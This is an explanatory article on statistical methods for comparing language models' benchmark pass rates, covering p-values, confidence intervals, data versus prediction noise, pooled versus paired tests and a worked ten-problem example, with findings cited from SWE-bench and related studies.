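# Statistical tests for comparing language models' pass rates on the same benchmark problems

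## What do we compare when two models take the same benchmark?

A benchmark is a fixed set of problems with a rule for deciding whether an answer passes. SWE-bench Verified, for example, consists of 500 issues from real software projects, and a model passes an issue if the project's automated tests succeed after the model changes the code. Developers compare models by their pass rates, the average share of problems each model gets right. This comparison needs statistics because every pass rate depends partly on chance. A model can solve a problem on one attempt and fail it on the next, and a benchmark with different problems of the same kind would have given a somewhat different pass rate.

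Usually, a team is comparing a model in service with a new variant of it on the same problems. If the old model passes 62% of them and the variant 65%, the team has to decide whether the three-point gain is real. Gains at the top of public leaderboards are often smaller than that. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, counted 13 rises in the top score on SWE-bench Verified during 2025. The median rise was 0.8 points, and seven of the 13 were smaller than 0.9 points, their estimate of how much luck inflates the leading score.

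A gap can also appear between two runs of the same model. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran several coding agents (a model plus the software that lets it read files and run commands) on SWE-bench Verified ten times each. One agent, which used the open model Qwen3-32B, passed 21.4% of the problems in its worst run and 26.4% in its best, with identical settings throughout. Across all twelve set-ups, the gap between the worst and best runs ranged from 2.2 to 6.0 points. Someone who saw only the worst and best Qwen3-32B runs, and thought they came from different agents, could report a five-point improvement.

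### The grid behind a pass rate

A pass rate summarizes a grid in which each row is a problem, each column is an attempt, and each cell holds a 1 for a pass or a 0 for a fail. With n problems and K attempts at each, the grid has n × K cells. For one of the agents above, that makes 500 rows, ten columns and 5,000 cells.

Adding up a row and dividing by K gives the per-problem success rate, and the pass rate is the average of these over the benchmark:

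success rate on problem i = (passes on problem i) / K

pass rate = (sum of the n success rates) / n

We can also average down each column, which gives the pass rate of one complete run through the benchmark. The average of the K run pass rates equals the average of the n per-problem success rates, because every cell counts equally in both.

The overall pass rate is therefore the same whether we average the rows or the columns first. Row averages often range from 0 to 1, because some problems are easy and some are nearly hopeless, while column averages usually lie within a few points of each other. This difference matters for testing because every test has a unit of analysis, which it treats as one independent observation, and that unit could be the attempt, the problem or the run.

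If two models both attempt every problem, their results form two grids whose rows line up. Public data are often incomplete. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Multi-SWE-bench* page covers 82 entries, mostly pairings of an agent and a model, and 2,078 software problems, but only 33% of the cells have a pass/fail verdict. An analyst can match two entries only on the problems where both have a verdict. If their averages include other problems, the difference between them may come from which problems each entry attempted.

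### The vocabulary of a test

A statistical test starts by assuming a null hypothesis. For two variants, this might be that they have the same expected pass rate, so any gap between their observed pass rates is due to chance. The p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if the null hypothesis were true.

The pass rate of the Qwen3-32B agent above had a standard deviation of 1.4 points from run to run, which is roughly the typical distance of a run from the average. Both runs in a comparison contribute chance error, so the gap between two single runs of this agent has a standard deviation of about 1.4 × √2, or 2.0 points. If such gaps follow a bell curve, about 31 of every 100 pairs of runs will differ by two points or more. So if a team ran an old and a new variant once each, and both were as variable as this agent, a two-point gain would have a p-value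 of about 0.31 and a four-point gain about 0.04. Both p-values apply only to the benchmark's 500 problems. They concern what NIST, the US standards agency, calls benchmark accuracy, as opposed to generalized accuracy, which covers the wider population of similar problems.

The significance level is a threshold the team fixes in advance, usually 0.05. A difference is called statistically significant when its p-value falls below that threshold. A false positive, or Type I error, is a significant result for two variants that are really equal. At a level of 0.05, a team that kept comparing equal models would get a false positive in about one of every twenty comparisons. A missed difference, or Type II error, is a non-significant result for two variants that really differ. For example, a variant might be three points better, but the p-value comes out at 0.2 and the team drops it. The test's power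 is the probability of detecting a real difference of a given size.

The calculation of a p-value assumes that the two models are equal, so a p-value of 0.03 does not mean that there is a 3% chance that they are equal. Suppose a team tries 100 variants, of which ten are real improvements and 90 change nothing, with a significance level of 0.05 and a power of 80%. About eight of the real improvements and four or five of the other 90 come out significant. More than a third of the team's significant results are then false, although every one of them has a p-value under 0.05. How far to trust a significant result depends on how often the team's ideas work, which the p-value does not measure.

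A p-value also doesn't measure the size of a gain. With enough problems, a gain of half a percentage point can have a tiny p-value, while a gain of 18 points on ten problems can have a large one. A large p-value is weak evidence that two models are equal, since a small benchmark may have too few problems to reveal a difference.

The standard error is the typical size of the chance error in an estimate. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives it as √(s(1 − s)/n) for one model that attempts each of n problems once, where s is the pass rate. The formula treats the problems as a random draw from a larger population. The standard error is 0.7 percentage points for a pass rate of 65.5% on 5,000 problems, and 2.2 points for a pass rate of 50% on 500 problems. At a given pass rate, halving the standard error takes four times as many problems.

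A 95% confidence interval runs from 1.96 standard errors below the estimate to 1.96 above it, so for the 65.5% pass rate it runs from about 64.2% to 66.8%. If we repeated the whole evaluation many times and computed an interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true pass rate. Intervals are most useful for the difference between two models' pass rates. In an invented example from Miller, one model trails another by 3.1 points on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, and the interval for the difference runs from 7.2 points behind to 1.0 point ahead. The interval includes zero, so the two models may be equal, but it also includes a seven-point deficit, which reporting only "not significant" would have hidden. The 1.96 rule relies on the central limit theorem, which says that averages of many independent observations approximately follow a bell curve. *Don't Use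 the CLT in LLM Evals* shows that on small benchmarks, methods based on this theorem usually produce intervals that are far too narrow.

It is easy to confuse how precisely someone has measured a model with how consistent the model is. *SafeLLM4SE* (Ortin, 2026) illustrates the difference with two hypothetical models, each run 100 times on a benchmark. Their averages are similar, at 52.9% and 54.0%, but the standard deviation across runs is 17.5 points for the first model and 34.4 for the second. The second model's confidence interval, from 47.3% to 60.7%, is therefore about twice as wide. More runs would narrow the interval but would not make the model more consistent.

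An effect size measures how large a difference is, regardless of whether chance could explain it. The simplest one for benchmarks is the difference in pass rates. If one model passes 47% of the problems and another passes 65%, the difference is 18 percentage points. Other effect sizes divide the difference by the spread of the scores. *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (2025) recommends reporting effect sizes together with a suitable test and advises against relying on a difference in averages alone.

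A parametric test, such as the paired t-test, uses the sizes of the scores and assumes that the scores, or their average, follow a distribution of a known shape, usually the bell curve. A rank-based test, such as the Mann-Whitney U test, puts the scores in order and uses only their positions, so the size of the gap between the best and second-best scores doesn't affect the result.

### How often reports leave the uncertainty out

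Much published work on benchmarks compares results without uncertainty estimates or statistical tests. For *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had 29 expert reviewers go through 445 articles that introduced language-model benchmarks at leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. Only 16.0% used either. The figure is somewhat uncertain, because when a second reviewer repeated the work for 46 of the articles, agreement over the whole questionnaire was moderate (0.52, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect). Still, reviewer error is very unlikely to have hidden a majority that used these methods. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) repeats the figure and cautions that it does not mean every reported difference is noise. For example, a gap of 30 percentage points on a thousand separate problems is too large to plausibly be due to chance.

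Some 2026 papers still report results without error bars, which is a problem when the gaps are small. *Automating ML for Science* (2026) answers "No" to the checklist question on error bars because its main experiments have one long run for each agent and task. It does give the mean and standard deviation of four runs on six of its benchmarks, and it warns readers against using it as a leaderboard. Relying on single runs is understandable because long agent runs are expensive, but readers can't judge close results in the main table. The main table of *A Matter of TASTE* (2026), another agent benchmark, also gives pass rates without intervals. *FlyAOC* (2026), which tests agents on collecting facts about fruit-fly genes, does give 95% intervals, but they reflect the choice of genes and leave out the variation from running the same agent again.

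When benchmark results have error bars, the bars are often narrower than readers suppose. *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors*, a blog post, reports that nearly all the error bars in plots published by AI companies show plus or minus one standard error. Such a bar is about half as long as a 95% interval and contains the true value only about 68% of the time. This difference can mislead readers, because small gaps between models are often noise. *evalci* (2026), the description of a software package for these calculations, notes that a two-point gap is frequently within the noise on a benchmark of a few thousand problems.

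### The example table

The numbers below are invented, and small enough to check by hand. Two models each make ten attempts at the same ten problems.

| Problem | Model A: passes in 10 attempts | Model B: passes in 10 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 10 | 10 |
| 3 | 9 | 10 |
| 4 | 6 | 9 |
| 5 | 5 | 9 |
| 6 | 3 | 8 |
| 7 | 2 | 4 |
| 8 | 1 | 4 |
| 9 | 1 | 0 |
| 10 | 0 | 1 |
| **Pass rate** | **47%** | **65%** |

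Model A's success rate is 0.6 on problem 4 and averages 0.47 across the ten problems. Model B averages 0.65, so it leads by 18 points. Both models always pass problems 1 and 2. B does better on seven of the other eight problems, and on problem 9 A passes once and B never does. Each model's pass counts range from 0 to 10, so the problems differ from one another far more than the two models do.

The tests in the following sections all use these same 200 attempts, yet their p-values range from about 0.0002 to about 0.38. One team could therefore report strong evidence that B is better, and another could report no significant difference, without either making an arithmetic error. The p-values differ because the tests answer different questions. Some tests count 200 observations, while others count ten problems per model. Some use the fact that A and B attempted the same problems, while others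 ignore it. Some test only whether B beats A on these ten problems, while others test whether B would beat A on other problems of the same kind.

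## Is the claim about these problems or about problems like them?

"Model B is better" can mean that B has the higher expected pass rate on exactly the problems in the benchmark, or on problems of that kind. In the example table, B could have the higher expected pass rate on the ten problems and still do worse on ten new ones, if the original ten happen to suit B. A team should decide which claim it is making before it picks a test, because chance affects the two claims differently.

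A claim about a model's accuracy can concern exactly these problems (benchmark accuracy) or problems like them (generalized accuracy). *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, NIST AI 800-3, February 2026) formally draws this distinction and estimates both quantities for 22 language models. NIST's *New Report*, an online summary, shows the results for GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions. The confidence intervals for generalized accuracy are wider because they also account for which questions the benchmark happens to contain. Some pairs of models therefore differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy, and both findings are correct.

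### Data noise and prediction noise

Suppose a model passes problem i with probability pᵢ. Its score on one attempt, 1 or 0, equals pᵢ plus a chance error with mean zero and variance pᵢ(1 − pᵢ). The variance is 0.25 when the model has an even chance of passing and zero when it always passes or always fails.

If we average K independent attempts at the problem, the variance of the error falls to pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)/K, while pᵢ itself stays the same. Now suppose that the problem is a random draw from a wider population, so that pᵢ varies too. Because the error averages zero whatever the value of pᵢ, the two variances simply add up, a result known as the law of total variance:

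variance of a per-problem success rate = D + P/K

D is the variance of pᵢ from problem to problem, which is the data noise. P is the average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ), which is the prediction noise in a single attempt. The pass rate averages n independent problems, so:

for generalized accuracy: variance of the pass rate = (D + P/K) / n

for benchmark accuracy: variance of the pass rate = P / (nK)

D is missing from the second formula because a repeat of the evaluation would use the same problems, with the same pᵢ. Miller and Wang (2025, *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*) both use this split. Adding problems reduces both kinds of noise, but adding attempts reduces only the prediction noise, so even with unlimited attempts the variance for generalized accuracy would be D/n.

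In an example from Miller, the success probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so the variance between problems (D) is 1/12 and the average variance between attempts at the same problem (P) is 1/6. Compared with one attempt per problem, two attempts cut the variance of the estimated pass rate by a third, and four cut it by half. No number of attempts can cut it by more than two thirds, because extra attempts don't reduce D.

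Repeated attempts can help even less on real benchmarks. In *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) gave 16 models five attempts at each of 99 recent programming problems from the website LeetCode. On average, a model passed all five attempts or failed all five on about 80% of the problems. That leaves little prediction noise to remove, so unlimited attempts would narrow the median model's interval for generalized accuracy by at most 14%. These results apply to one benchmark at a temperature of 0.3 (temperature sets how random a model's answers are), and repeated attempts would probably help more at a higher temperature.

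Lowering the temperature doesn't solve the problem. In Miller's example, a model at temperature zero always gives its likelier answer, so every pᵢ becomes 0 or 1. P falls from 1/6 to zero, but D rises from 1/12 to 1/4. The variance of a single run stays at 1/4, and repeated attempts can no longer reduce it. Wang found a similar shift on CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code. Most of the variance came from prediction noise at a temperature of 0.8 and from data noise at 0.2, while the total barely changed.

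Wang also reports that prediction noise is usually larger than data noise in the difference between two models. The same problems tend to be hard for both models, so much of the data noise cancels out. This is why the result seems to contradict Zhou and colleagues.

### Testing the claim about exactly these ten problems

The claim determines the unit of analysis. If the claim is about generalized accuracy, the problem is the unit, and the ten attempts at a problem only make that problem's single observation more precise. The example table then holds ten observations per model. If the claim is about benchmark accuracy, the problems are fixed and only the attempts could have come out differently. All 100 attempts per model then count as observations, but we have to measure the chance error within each problem, around that problem's own success rate.

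For benchmark accuracy, the null hypothesis is that models A and B have the same expected pass rate on these ten problems. If a model passes a fraction s of its K attempts at a problem, the estimated variance of that pass rate is s(1 − s)/(K − 1). Dividing by K − 1 instead of K corrects for using the observed rate in place of the true one. On problem 4, this gives 0.6 × 0.4 / 9 = 0.027 for A and 0.9 × 0.1 / 9 = 0.010 for B. The estimated variance is zero on problems 1 and 2 because both models passed every attempt.

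Over all ten problems, s(1 − s) adds up to 1.13 for A and 0.91 for B. The pass rate is an average over ten problems, so we divide by 10² as well as by 9:

variance of the difference = (1.13 + 0.91) / (9 × 10²) = 0.00227

standard error = √0.00227 = 0.048, or 4.8 points

z = 18 / 4.8 = 3.8

The z-score is the number of standard errors between the observed difference and zero. A z of 3.8 gives a p-value of about 0.0002, and the 95% confidence interval for B's lead runs from about 9 to 27 points.

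The calculation probably overstates the certainty of the result a little. Zhou and colleagues simulated the single-model version with 99 problems and five attempts at each, and their 95% intervals contained the true benchmark accuracy in only 91% to 95% of the simulations. The bell-curve approximation is rougher here, with only ten problems. That matters little for a z of 3.8, but it could change whether a z of 2.1 counts as significant.

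This p-value applies only to these ten problems. The usual test for a claim about similar problems, such as how B would do on an eleventh, is the paired t-test, which treats the ten paired differences as its observations.

### Pooling all the attempts

A common shortcut is to ignore which problem each attempt was on and compare 47 passes in 100 attempts with 65 in 100. The standard error of the difference is then √(0.47 × 0.53/100 + 0.65 × 0.35/100), or 6.9 percentage points, which gives a z of about 2.6 and a p-value of about 0.01.

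The formula assumes that a model's 100 attempts are independent, as if each one were at a freshly drawn problem. But as Miller points out, several answers to the same problem are not independent draws. If A passes problem 1 once, it will very likely pass it again, and if it fails problem 10 once, it will probably fail it again.

In terms of D and P, pooling gives a model's pass rate a variance of (D + P)/(nK). For benchmark accuracy this is too large, because D should not be there at all. For generalized accuracy it is too small, because it divides D by nK when only n different problems went into the average. Model A's pass rate of 47% shows how far apart the answers can be:

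| How the calculation treats A's 100 attempts | Standard error |
|---|---|
| Ten attempts at each of ten fixed problems | 3.5 points |
| 100 unrelated attempts (pooling) | 5.0 points |
| Ten problems drawn from a wider population | 12.3 points |

The size of the second error depends on the correlation between attempts at the same problem, ρ = D/(D + P). Pooling understates the variance for generalized accuracy by a factor of 1 + (K − 1)ρ, called the design effect. For model A, ρ is about 0.52 and the design effect is about 5.7, so its 100 attempts estimate generalized accuracy about as precisely as single attempts at 17 different problems would.

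In Zhou and colleagues' data, the pooled interval for the median model was 2.05 times too narrow for generalized accuracy and 1.96 times too wide for benchmark accuracy. In their simulations, pooled 95% intervals contained the true generalized accuracy only 60% to 72% of the time and the true benchmark accuracy almost always.

When two models attempt the same problems, some data noise is common to both and cancels out in the comparison. A pooled test of generalized accuracy can therefore be too strict or too lenient, depending on how strongly the two models' success rates correlate across problems.

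### Estimating prediction noise from whole runs

Many teams estimate prediction noise more directly, by running the benchmark several times and taking the standard deviation of the runs' pass rates. This is correct on average if the attempts are independent, but very imprecise because it reduces each run to a single number.

Wang simulated a benchmark of 100 problems with five runs, in which every attempt was a coin flip. He estimated the variance of a run's pass rate from the five run pass rates and, separately, from the scatter of the five attempts at each problem. Over 10,000 simulations, the variance of the run-level estimates was about 500 times that of the per-problem estimates. The run-level estimate is typically off by about 70%, and the per-problem estimate by about 3%.

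This example favors the per-problem method because its problems are coin flips. If only 20 of the 100 problems were coin flips and the other 80 gave the same result on every run, the advantage would be about 100-fold. Still, the method requires no extra runs, since anyone who has run the benchmark five times already has the per-problem data.

### The dispute over error bars from repeated runs

Some benchmark reports give confidence intervals that reflect only prediction noise. Wang calls the intervals for Terminal-Bench, a set of fewer than 100 command-line tasks for agents, "incorrect" for this reason. He gives an example with 100 true-or-false questions, of which model A gets 50 right and model B 52. If each model gave the same answers on every run, error bars from repeated runs would have zero width, and B's lead would look certain. But each model's score would typically shift by about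 five on another 100 questions of the same kind, so a lead of two is weak evidence that B is better at such questions.

In practice, error bars from reruns can be close to zero. *Noise Floor Audit for Agent Benchmarks* (2026) reports reruns at temperature zero of function-calling tests, in which a model has to call a piece of software correctly. Only 0.7% to 2.7% of the tasks ever changed their result, depending on the service. Long agent tasks are less repeatable. Bjarnason and colleagues found standard deviations above 1.5 points on SWE-bench Verified even at temperature zero.

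These error bars can be defended as a correct answer to a narrower question. Ye (2026), in *Variance-adaptive confidence regions for fixed-benchmark binomial mixtures, with application to LLM evaluation*, argues that a repeat of the evaluation would use the same problems, so the spread in their difficulty is not sampling noise. For example, a model that always solves half of the problems and never solves the other half has a pass rate of exactly 50% in every run. Its benchmark accuracy has no sampling error, but an interval that counted the spread in difficulty as noise would still give it one. Ye considers benchmark accuracy the right target for reporting performance on a published benchmark, comparing two models on the same problems, and auditing a fixed collection of items.

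Wang accepts that accounting for prediction noise is enough when the particular questions matter in themselves, as in a driving test with published questions or a list of important open problems. Ye accepts that the wider population is the target when the problems stand in for a kind of task. They mainly disagree about which case is typical, and Wang seems to be right that it is the second. Few people care whether an agent can complete those particular command-line tasks. *Validity*, a chapter of a Stanford textbook on AI measurement, says that "we almost never care about those particular items". An interval from repeated runs is fine if its caption limits it to the fixed set, but most leaderboard readers will assume it also covers similar problems.

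Using the narrow interval for the broad claim can badly understate the uncertainty. *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2026) tests this with simulated scores for agents that operate a computer. It uses the bootstrap, which repeatedly draws new samples from the data to see how much the result varies. When the bootstrap redrew only the repeated attempts, its 95% intervals contained the true score 17% of the time. Redrawing the environment configurations as well raised this to 56%, and also redrawing the scenarios raised it to 95%. The true score here covers environments and scenarios beyond those tested, so the 17% does not show that the narrow intervals are wrong for accuracy on the benchmark itself.

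### When a whole run shares the same luck

The formulas so far assume that, for a given set of problems, attempts in the same run are independent. This fails if something, such as an overloaded server, raises or lowers the results of an entire run. If these run-wide shifts have variance W, the pass rate of one run on fixed problems has variance P/n + W. Adding problems does not reduce W. The one real advantage of whole-run scores is that their spread includes W, which the per-problem estimate of prediction noise omits, though five runs are too few to detect a modest shift.

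Buran and Čadek give some evidence of this extra variation in *Benchmarks as Random Variables*, where they report that repeated evaluations often vary more than independent pass/fail attempts would, especially for agents. Standard methods then substantially underestimate the uncertainty, although the ranking of agents hardly changed in their data.

The clearest measurements concern computing resources. In Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals*, the same Claude model attempted Terminal-Bench 2.0 under six settings for memory and processing power. With no limits, it scored six percentage points higher than under the strictest limits (p < 0.01). Part of the gain came from fewer infrastructure errors, which fell from 5.8% to 0.5% of tasks. On 227 SWE-bench problems with ten attempts at each, five times the memory added only 1.54 percentage points. Terminal-Bench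 has since calibrated its resource limits by Anthropic's method, and version 4.0 has fewer timeouts and errors than version 3.0.

Repeating a benchmark does not reveal the effect of a resource limit that stays the same in every run. The limit does, however, distort comparisons between scores that two teams obtained on different machines. Anthropic therefore suggests skepticism about leaderboard gaps below three points unless the set-ups are documented and matched.

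The evidence that server load affects pass rates is mixed. Anthropic's engineers noticed pass rates changing with the time of day but did not measure the effect. Tschisgale and Wulff (2026), in *Daily and Weekly Periodicity in Large Language Model Performance*, sent the same physics task to GPT-4o ten times every three hours for about three months. Daily and weekly cycles explained about 20% of the variance in the ten-answer averages and moved the average score by up to 14% of the full scale. They suggest server load as the cause but had no data on it, and they tested only one model on one task. *GardenBench* (2026), which tests models daily, also reports swings large enough to change the models' ranking from one day to the next, but ordinary prediction noise could also cause such swings.

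*API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026), by contrast, reports little effect of time. Across five runs, the hour of the day explained less than 0.11% of the variance in whether answers were correct, and the day of the week less than 0.04%. These figures are not directly comparable with the 20% above, which is a share of the variance left after averaging ten answers. Averaging removes about nine tenths of the variance, so that 20% is only about 2% of the variance between single answers. Even 0.11% is not negligible if a whole run shares the shift, since at a pass rate near 50% it would correspond to hourly shifts with a standard deviation of about 1.7 points. The study therefore makes large time-of-day effects unlikely for the services it tested, but a shift of about a point remains possible.

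A team can protect against run-wide shifts by running both models during the same hours on the same machines, and by spreading the runs over several days, as Anthropic recommends. If it still suspects such shifts, the run becomes the unit of analysis for the claim about fixed problems, which leaves only K observations per model, five or ten in most studies.

A claim can also be about a model with particular software around it, or about the model whatever software it uses. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) used agent results from 22 benchmarks to measure how reliably each benchmark ranks its entries, on a scale from 0 to 1. Reliability was between 0.935 and 0.994 for fixed combinations of a model and its agent software, but between 0.148 and 0.841 for the underlying models. If a model works unusually well with one piece of software, that advantage matters to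 a company that will deploy the pair, but it is noise in a ranking of models. Even infinitely many similar tasks would have raised the reliability of the model rankings by at most about 0.10, because the benchmarks had tried each model with too few kinds of software.

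## Why should scores be compared problem by problem?

In the example table, both models pass problem 1 every time and almost never pass problem 10. This difference reflects the problems' difficulty and is little evidence of which model is better. A test that compares only the two averages treats all the variation in difficulty as chance error, so it cannot distinguish B's 18-point lead from chance. Subtracting A's score from B's on each problem before averaging removes most of that variation.

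### The paired t-test, step by step

The paired t-test does this subtraction. Its null hypothesis is that the average paired difference is zero over the whole population of similar problems, so it tests a claim about generalized accuracy. For the example table, counting passes out of ten:

1. Take the difference, B minus A, on each problem. The ten differences are 0, 0, 1, 3, 4, 5, 2, 3, −1 and 1.
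2. Average them. They add up to 18, so the average is 1.8.
3. Find the standard error of that average. The squared deviations from 1.8 add up to 33.6. Dividing by n − 1 = 9 gives a variance of 3.73 and a standard deviation of 1.93. Dividing the standard deviation by √10 gives a standard error of 0.61.
4. Divide the average by its standard error, which gives t = 1.8 / 0.61 = 2.95, and compare this with the t distribution on n − 1 = 9 degrees of freedom.

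The t distribution looks like the bell curve but has heavier tails, which account for the uncertainty in estimating the standard deviation from the same few differences. The test has nine degrees of freedom because the ten deviations must add up to zero, so any nine of them determine the tenth. The p-value is about 0.016, whereas the bell curve would have given 0.003. With several hundred problems, the two distributions are almost identical.

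With the t distribution's cut-off of 2.26 instead of 1.96, the 95% interval for B's lead is 4 to 32 points. This is wider than the interval of 9 to 27 points for these ten problems alone because it also includes data noise.

The test uses a model's ten attempts at a problem only to compute its success rate on that problem. Attempt 3 by model A has no connection with attempt 3 by model B, so an analyst who subtracts same-numbered attempts and tests the 100 differences repeats the pooling error.

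### The unpaired test on the same data

The usual unpaired test is Welch's t-test, which treats the two models' scores as separate samples and lets them have different variances. If s_A² and s_B² are the variances of the two models' scores across the problems, the formulas are:

paired: t = average difference / √(s_d² / n), where s_d² is the variance of the differences

unpaired: t = average difference / √(s_A² / n + s_B² / n)

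When both models have scores on n problems, Welch's test has (n − 1)(s_A² + s_B²)² / (s_A⁴ + s_B⁴) degrees of freedom. In the example table, the variances are 15.12 for A and 15.17 for B, which gives 18 degrees of freedom and a standard error of 1.74. The t-value is 1.03 and the p-value is about 0.32. The interval for B's lead runs from −19 to 55 points.

Comparing two separate error bars by eye has the same weakness. A's 95% interval (19% to 75%) overlaps heavily with B's (37% to 93%), even though the difference is significant in the paired test.

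### Where the gain comes from

Both tests have the same numerator, so the denominator makes the whole difference. On problem i, the deviation of the paired difference from its average equals B's deviation from B's average minus A's deviation from A's average. If we square this, add up over the problems and divide by n − 1, we get:

s_d² = s_A² + s_B² − 2 Cov(A, B)

The covariance, Cov(A, B), is the sum over problems of A's deviation from its average times B's deviation from its average, divided by n − 1. It is positive when the two models tend to score above or below their averages on the same problems. Pairing subtracts twice the covariance from the variance, so it helps when the same problems are hard for both models.

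In the example table the covariance is 13.28, so the variance of the differences is 15.12 + 15.17 − 26.56 = 3.73. Dividing the covariance by the two standard deviations gives a correlation of 0.88. When two models' scores vary equally, the variance of the differences is (1 − correlation) times the sum of the two models' variances, here about 12%. An unpaired test would need about 81 problems per model to match the standard error of the paired test on ten.

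Miller derives the same result and recommends the paired standard error wherever it is feasible, but his worked example understates the gain. In the example, two models' scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and have a correlation of 0.5. He reports that pairing cuts the variance by a third, from 1/6 to 1/9. Twice the covariance is 1/12, so the variance falls by half, to 1/12.

Pairing only reduces data noise. A's luck on a problem is independent of B's, so chance variation between attempts adds nothing to the covariance. In the earlier notation, where p is a model's success probability on a problem, D its variance across problems and P the average prediction noise in one attempt:

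variance of the average difference = [D_A + D_B − 2 Cov(p_A, p_B) + (P_A + P_B)/K] / n

Estimating each part from the example table gives these standard errors for B's lead, in percentage points:

| Source of error | Unpaired | Paired |
|---|---|---|
| Data noise | 16.7 | 3.8 |
| Prediction noise | 4.8 | 4.8 |
| Both together | 17.4 | 6.1 |

After pairing, prediction noise makes up most of the remaining variance, which fits Wang's finding on real benchmarks. Extra attempts at each problem therefore reduce the standard error more. With unlimited attempts at the same ten problems, the paired standard error would fall from 6.1 to 3.8 points, while the unpaired one would fall only from 17.4 to 16.7.

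### How strongly models' scores correlate in practice

Anthropic's *A statistical approach to model evaluations* (2024), a summary of Miller's paper, reports correlations of 0.3 to 0.7 between frontier models' scores on popular benchmarks. If the two models' scores vary equally, these correlations make the paired standard error 16% to 45% smaller than the unpaired one. The example table's correlation of 0.88 is higher partly because each score averages ten attempts, which reduces the random variation that lowers a correlation. Single attempts by these two models would correlate at only about 0.5.

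Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, made 40 comparisons among five open models on four benchmarks. An unpaired analysis needed a median of 2.15 times as many problems as a paired one to detect the same gap, with a range of 1.33 to 5.39 across comparisons. These ratios closely match the theoretical value, 1 / (1 − correlation).

### Wang's rule of thumb

The correlation often isn't known in advance. Wang's rule of thumb for that case, based on more than 100,000 pairs of models, is that with one attempt per problem, the paired difference has about the same standard error as one model's pass rate. On 500 problems, at a pass rate near 50%, both are about 2.2 points, while an unpaired comparison has a standard error of 3.2 points. With pairing, a gap therefore needs to be about 4.4 points to reach p < 0.05, instead of 6.2.

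Wang explains the rule with a simple theory of problem difficulty. It assumes that both models have the same success probability u on a given problem, and that u varies from problem to problem according to a Beta(p, 1 − p) distribution, where p is the pass rate. This distribution has mean p and piles up near 0 and 1, so that most problems are either very easy or nearly hopeless. The derivation takes three steps:

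1. On a problem with success probability u, B passes and A fails with probability u(1 − u), and the reverse is equally likely. The difference in scores is therefore +1 or −1 with probability u(1 − u) each, and otherwise 0. Its average is zero and its variance is 2u(1 − u).
2. Under Beta(p, 1 − p), the average of u is p and the average of u² is p(p + 1)/2. The average of u(1 − u) is therefore p − p(p + 1)/2, which equals p(1 − p)/2.
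3. Doubling this gives p(1 − p) for the variance of the difference. That is exactly the variance of a single pass/fail score with pass rate p, so the two standard errors are equal.

The assumption that both models have identical success probabilities is too strong. It implies that a paired difference contains no data noise, so unlimited attempts would reduce its standard error to zero. Wang's measurements show that some data noise remains. On MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, it is typically less than half as large as the prediction noise. The rule is also limited to models with similar pass rates, since Wang plots only pairs within five standard errors of each other.

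The paired standard error should shrink relative to the single-model one as the number of attempts per problem, K, grows. The predicted ratio is √(2/(K + 1)), which is 0.43 for ten attempts. In the example table the ratio is 0.50.

The rule fails for models that score close to chance on multiple-choice tests such as MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. A model that guesses among four options has a 1/4 chance of answering each problem correctly, so pairing has no shared difficulty to remove. The noise is then close to that of two independent samples, about √2 times the rule's estimate.

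Nearly deterministic models can also break the pattern. Wang found two outliers on SWE-bench Verified, both from SWE-Fixer, a code repair system that used a deterministic filter instead of having the model make a new attempt. Llama models run on the program vLLM varied less than expected between attempts, probably because of faulty settings, and showed more data noise than other models. But on CRUXEval, the total noise followed the rule even at the low temperature, where data noise dominated. The theory does not explain why, and Wang asks for more data.

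### Two training runs on SWE-bench Verified

Developers often test saved versions of a model, called checkpoints, during training and plot their pass rates. Wang reanalyzed such a plot for two training runs, A and B, that started from the same checkpoint. On the 500 problems of SWE-bench Verified, run B scored higher than A throughout. He used the bootstrap to estimate how often B would still lead if the benchmark had contained other problems.

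Resampling the problems without pairing the scores showed no usable difference between the runs. Keeping the two models' scores on each problem together gave B's lead a z-score of 1.7 (p ≈ 0.09). Also averaging each problem's scores over five consecutive checkpoints raised the z-score to 3.5 (p ≈ 0.0005).

That increase is close to what five independent attempts per problem would give, since 1.7 × √5 is 3.8. It is so large because almost all the noise left after pairing was prediction noise. Wang estimates that the remaining data noise for these two runs was about a sixth of the prediction noise. Wang's online data for 150 models on SWE-bench Verified show a similar pattern. The data noise is typically 1.8 points in a single model's pass rate, but only 0.22 points in a paired difference between two models, which has a total standard error of 1.9 points.

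The z-score of 3.5 is good evidence that run B was better than run A over those five checkpoints, but weaker evidence that B's training method is better, because another run of the same method might turn out differently. Wang also compared models that differed only in their random training seed. The number of pairs that differed significantly was higher than chance would produce on the nq benchmark and lower on HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning.

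Pairing and averaging work well together on small benchmarks. For two typical models near 50% on HumanEval's 164 problems, Wang estimates that an unpaired comparison of single attempts needs an 11-point gap to reach p < 0.05. Pairing or averaging alone lowers this to about 8 points, and using both lowers it to between 2 and 4.

### When pairing gains little

If two models succeed on unrelated sets of problems, the covariance is near zero, and subtracting it barely changes the standard error. *ORQA* (Krishnan, Chang and Nagaraj, 2026), a 480-question test of professional knowledge, reports both high and low correlations between models. The correlation is 0.94 for GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, which would make the paired standard error about a quarter of the unpaired one. It is only 0.07 for GPT-4o mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, which would make the paired standard error about 4% smaller than the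 unpaired one.

The low correlation is a side effect of how the test was built. The test excludes every question that GPT-4o mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and a third model all answered correctly, which removes many of the successes that the models had in common. Selecting problems this way can therefore produce low correlations even when the models would normally find the same problems hard.

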